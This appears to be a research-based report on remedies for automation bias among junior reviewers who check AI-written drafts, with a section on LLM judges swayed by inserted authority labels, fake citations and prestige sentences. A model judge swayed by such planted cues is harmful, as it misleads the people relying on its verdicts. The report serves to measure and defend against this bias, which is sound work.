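If a cue-swap test shows that the shop's juniors approve more wrong drafts when the drafts cite the policy, the simplest remedy is to hide the citation. Other remedies leave the cue in place but make reviewers think or check first, or make it safer to disagree. The right remedy depends on why the juniors defer. An anonymous vote, for instance, won't help a reviewer who can't find the error. Few trials have tested these remedies against authority cues, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on over-reliance on AI advice in general.

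### Hiding or standardising the cue

A reviewer can't defer to a name or credential she never sees. For example, reviewers of a finance paper by Smith and Inoua were far harsher when they saw no author's name than when they saw the name of Smith, a Nobel laureate. Software can easily strip names, credentials and endorsements from a draft.

Hiding the section number would remove useful evidence, because a careful reviewer can use a correct number to find the relevant text. The shop could instead show the text of the cited section next to the draft. A reviewer who can see that section 4 is about delivery times has less reason to be impressed by the citation. This has not been tested on new reviewers, and the experienced Snapchat moderators were no more accurate when they saw the relevant rule.

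Tone is harder to hide, because a model that rewrites every draft in the same plain style may also change what the draft promises.

Standardising the form of the advice is another option. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

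The shop's AI could likewise write "the order is 40 days old" instead of "a refund is due". But a flag also leaves out the recommendation, so this did not test wording alone. People who pay less attention to flags from a biased AI may also pay less attention to flags from a good one.

### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this design and two similar ones on 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested replacements. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the three designs being tested, workers had to choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers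 call such designs cognitive forcing because they aim to make people think before they accept advice.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, workers followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time under cognitive forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It did not improve accuracy across all questions combined, and workers found it more complex. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work as well as recording an answer.

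Buçinca and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that cognitive forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased how often these people chose the correct ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29%, but the rest also improved, from 9% to 26%.

An answer that a reviewer gives before seeing the AI's output can also be worth keeping in its own right. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely each of three defendants was to be guilty. In the last case, a supposed AI contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing its assessment, 66.2% gave the answer that the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it.

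The early judges then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change their own judgment. Only 43.2% gave the right answer at this step, not significantly more than the 34.2% among people who had seen the AI's assessment first. Of the 74 early judges, only ten accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright, while 32 moved to a "medium" probability of guilt.

The shop should therefore store both the first and final answers. It shouldn't always prefer the first, because the AI also helped people when it was right. In the two cases where the AI's assessment was correct, 63.2% of people who saw it before judging got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. When the first and final answers differ, the shop has good reason to send the draft to someone who can check it.

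Professionals may stick to their first answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight recorded provisional diagnoses before they saw the AI's, and later changed only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. These eight reported 65% of the abnormalities that the AI flagged, while the 11 who saw its flags from the start reported 71%.

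For findings that radiologists usually agree on, participants who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. The extra step added no time on average, as both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Forcing is also more practical for quick decisions, such as whether to give a refund, than for checking summaries of long reports,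 because reviewers can't write their own summary each time.

Teaching people about cognitive errors is cheaper but has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which this training improved mental health professionals' diagnoses in written cases and a study in which it did not reduce medical students' errors.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

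Reviewers often need help, and the form of that help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI that searched the web and rated the same sentences.

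On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the human raters. The experiments on assistance focused on these sentences because a company would most want people to check them. Separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, saw different parts of the AI's output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
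|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better than no assistance | Significantly worse |
| Verdict alone | Significantly better | No significant change |
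| Search results alone | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, to 73.3%. The fullest explanations helped more when the AI was right, by nearly 15 points. But the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences, so a loss of 22 to 23 points on those would cancel the gain.

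These results seem to conflict with those of Chanda and colleagues, who found that physicians often abandoned a right answer when a quoted passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one. This may be because the physicians saw the AI's answer next to the passages, while a rater who sees only quotations has no proposed answer to fit them to. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also compared retrieved passages with AI explanations, and Jain and colleagues report that the passages did not lead to over-reliance there either.

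The benefit did not last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Quoted evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence cut the odds of a correct rating by about 27%. A display that helps beginners can make the same team less accurate a few months later, so the shop should test it again as its reviewers improve.

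### Checking claims, feedback and equal effort

Checking each claim against its source lets reviewers use a citation as evidence rather than as an authority cue, but it is slow. The DeepMind raters averaged about 2.4 minutes per sentence across the full set when they worked alone, and about 4.2 minutes in the experiments on harder sentences. At those speeds, a ten-sentence answer would take 24 to 42 minutes to check.

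A team that can't check every claim could check a random sample, though it would often miss isolated errors. Checking two of ten claims at random has a 20% chance of finding the error if one claim is false, and a 53% chance of finding at least one error if three are false.

Making each check easier may work better. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. The shop could put the source passage beside each claim and ask the reviewer to mark the words that support it. She may still mistake a relevant passage for proof, as the physicians did. Marking the words should make that mistake less likely, but this needs testing.

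Reviewers rarely learn when the AI was wrong. Planting known errors in drafts and giving reviewers feedback on them addresses this problem. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students became wary of a bad assistant only when they saw the right answers. Someone in the organization has to prepare the drafts and explain each error. The set must include correct drafts, or reviewers will learn that rejecting is always safe. It should also cover several types of error.

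Disagreement should take no more work than approval. Beck and colleagues found that workers who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to click. A team can make both decisions a single click and have someone else write the corrected reply, but reviewers will then probably reject a few more good drafts. Asking for a reason with every decision, approvals included, would also equalise the effort, but it would slow everyone down, and many reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence each time.

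### Remedies for fear of rank

A second rating protects against deference only if the second reviewer can't see the first reviewer's answer. Suppose two juniors judge every draft separately and a senior checks any draft that either of them rejects. In the invented test results, juniors approved 42% of wrong drafts when the cue was present. If their errors were independent, both would approve a wrong draft about 18% of the time ($0.42^2$).

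The senior reviewer would also have to check $1 - 0.88^2$, or about 23%, of the correct drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts with 100 errors, 285 would reach her. In practice, a cue that misleads one junior reviewer will often mislead the other, so more errors would get through than calculated here. Hiding the cue from one of them should help. If that reviewer approved 30% of wrong drafts, as in the version without the cue, about 13% of wrong drafts would get past both.

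Anonymous votes make it harder for a superior to punish disagreement. At the AI conference studied by Rastogi and colleagues, final decisions favoured senior reviewers' views less often when reviewers could not see each other's names. However, anonymity prevents anyone from asking an objector what she meant, and in a team of four, colleagues may still recognise her.

Juniors can also rate before seniors do, so that they have no senior opinion to copy. Reviewers in Teplitskiy's experiment often changed their scores after seeing other people's, which is a good reason to hide all ratings until everyone has finished. Software can do this at almost no cost. This safeguard fails if juniors can later change their ratings to match the seniors' and the system keeps only the revised version.

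Reviewers also need someone to take objections to, preferably a person who did not write the policy or build the AI. When Milgram's participants saw two peers refuse to continue, most of them refused too, so a log of cases where senior staff upheld a reviewer's rejection of an AI output might encourage other reviewers to object. Leaving objections unanswered would probably discourage them.

Penalties can make approval the sensible choice even for a reviewer who thinks the draft is wrong. Let $p$ be her estimate of the chance that the draft is right, $a$ the penalty for a rejection that a senior overrules, $b$ the penalty for approving an error, and $q$ the chance that anybody discovers the error. If a senior checks every rejection correctly, rejecting costs her $pa$ on average and approving costs her $(1-p)qb$. It pays her to reject only when

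$$p < \frac{qb}{a + qb}.$$

If the two penalties are equal and one error in 20 is discovered, she should reject a draft only when she thinks it has less than a 4.8% chance of being right. So she would approve a draft she was 90% sure was wrong.

Removing the penalty for overruled rejections removes this incentive to approve drafts. But if wrong rejections carry no penalty, a cautious reviewer may reject nearly everything. The shop can prevent this by judging reviewers on seeded drafts, where it can count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and ignoring how often seniors overrule them in ordinary work.

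### Speaking up in aviation and medicine

No published trial seems to have tested whether any of these remedies makes annotators less afraid to contradict senior colleagues. The closest evidence comes from jobs where people can die if someone doesn't speak up. In 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off at Tenerife while another aircraft was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the runway was clear, and the captain insisted that it was. The planes collided, and 583 people died.

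Airlines later adopted crew resource management, which trains junior crew to voice concerns and captains to listen. The number of accidents this has prevented is hard to estimate because aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same period. The training has not ended the problem. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who reported staying silent in about half of the situations in which they could have spoken up about safety.

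Trials of training doctors to speak up have had mixed results. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 anaesthesia trainees to challenge a doubtful decision twice before taking further action. In a second simulated operation, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and better than in the first, though some of that improvement may have come from familiarity with the simulator. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial of a 50-minute workshop with 71 practising anaesthetists and found no significant effect on whether they spoke up.

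Practice with real feedback may explain the better result, but the trainees were also earlier in their careers. Annotators have more time than a flight crew and can object in writing, but many have never met the person who would read the objection and can lose work without explanation. Training them to speak up would do little about either problem.

### Replacing reviewers with model judges

Authority cues also affect the verdicts of model judges, even though they face no career risk. *The Judge Who Never Admits* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B by swapping labels between two answers. For the "expert" label, the paper reports a result only for GPT-4o, and it matches the unacknowledged 18-point shift in the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues.

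On short stories, labels describing the writers as educated or uneducated shifted Qwen3's choices by 74 points, Claude 3 Haiku's by 65 and GPT-4o's by 8. Across all the labels tested, the label appeared in about 10% of the judges' explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories. Acknowledging a label did not prevent its influence. The supposed date of a factual answer appeared in 57% of Qwen3's explanations, yet swapping the dates still shifted its choices by 32 points.

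*Justice or Prejudice?* added invented citations to answers and found that judges were more open about their preference for the cited answers. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict after the citations were added, and how often it did so when it judged the same unchanged pair again.

| Judge | Changed after a fake citation | Changed with nothing altered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% |
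| Qwen2 72B | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict only slightly more often with a fake citation than without one, so most of its changes were probably noise. Invented web addresses influenced the judges less than invented books or quotations did.

Newer models respond to prestige too. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 conference papers and added one sentence about where each came from. Calling the source a world-leading lab raised scores by an average of 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while calling it a lesser-known institution lowered them by 0.72. The human reviewers of Smith and Inoua's paper also reacted to both names, but the famous name had the larger effect.

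Rank can also influence models that answer questions themselves. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions with a line saying that someone favoured one option. For a small DeepSeek-R1 model, endorsing a wrong option lowered accuracy on medical questions by 1.9 points when the endorser was a first-year medical student and by 35.6 points when the endorser was a board-certified physician. Other models generally showed a similar pattern, including those designed to reason at length. But the researchers read the answers from the models' probabilities for each option, without letting them write out any reasoning, so reasoning might still reduce the effect.

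All of these models are now old, so a company should run a cue-swap test on the judge it actually uses. Testing a model is much easier than testing people, because it can rate thousands of pairs overnight, scoring each version without any memory of the other. Software can also remove labels before the text reaches the judge. *Justice or Prejudice?* suggests instructing judges to ignore identity information and having a model check for biasing material first. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 each identified authority bias in 84% of test cases.

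Replacing only some human judgements may be better than replacing all of them. When Jain and colleagues let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the other 15% to raters with quoted evidence, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This works only if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well and people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they are given.

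### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output. The article does not require evidence that they resist wrong advice.

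Article 26, which matters more for junior reviewers, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior reviewer who can't overrule the AI without a superior's permission would be a poor choice. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

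The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Organisations should confirm which dates are in force before planning. Ordinary refund decisions and general data annotation are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

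### A review procedure for a small team

A shop with three juniors and one senior could combine the cheaper remedies in this order:

1. Collect past drafts, both right and wrong, and have two people who know the policy agree on the correct decision for each. Use these as seeds, and tell the juniors that the queue contains some.
2. Test the cue before hiding it, by adding it to a random half of the seeds. A small team will detect only large effects. With 100 judgements of wrong drafts in each version, approval would have to rise from 30% to about 49% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
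3. If the cue raises approval of wrong drafts, remove credentials and endorsements from the display and replace section numbers with the text of the section.
4. Have the junior read the customer's request and record her own decision before she opens the draft. Keep that answer even if she changes her mind.
5. Show her the draft with the relevant evidence, but without another model's verdict or confidence score. Ask her to check each promise against the policy, then approve or reject with one click.
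6. For expensive refunds, get a second junior's rating and keep both ratings sealed until they have finished.
7. Send every rejection to the senior without the junior's name, along with any draft on which the junior's first and final decisions differ. The senior gives a short reason for her decision, and nobody loses pay or work because she overruled them.
8. Go through the seeded drafts with the juniors each week, including the good drafts they rejected. Every few months, check whether the evidence display still helps, and drop it if they do as well without it.
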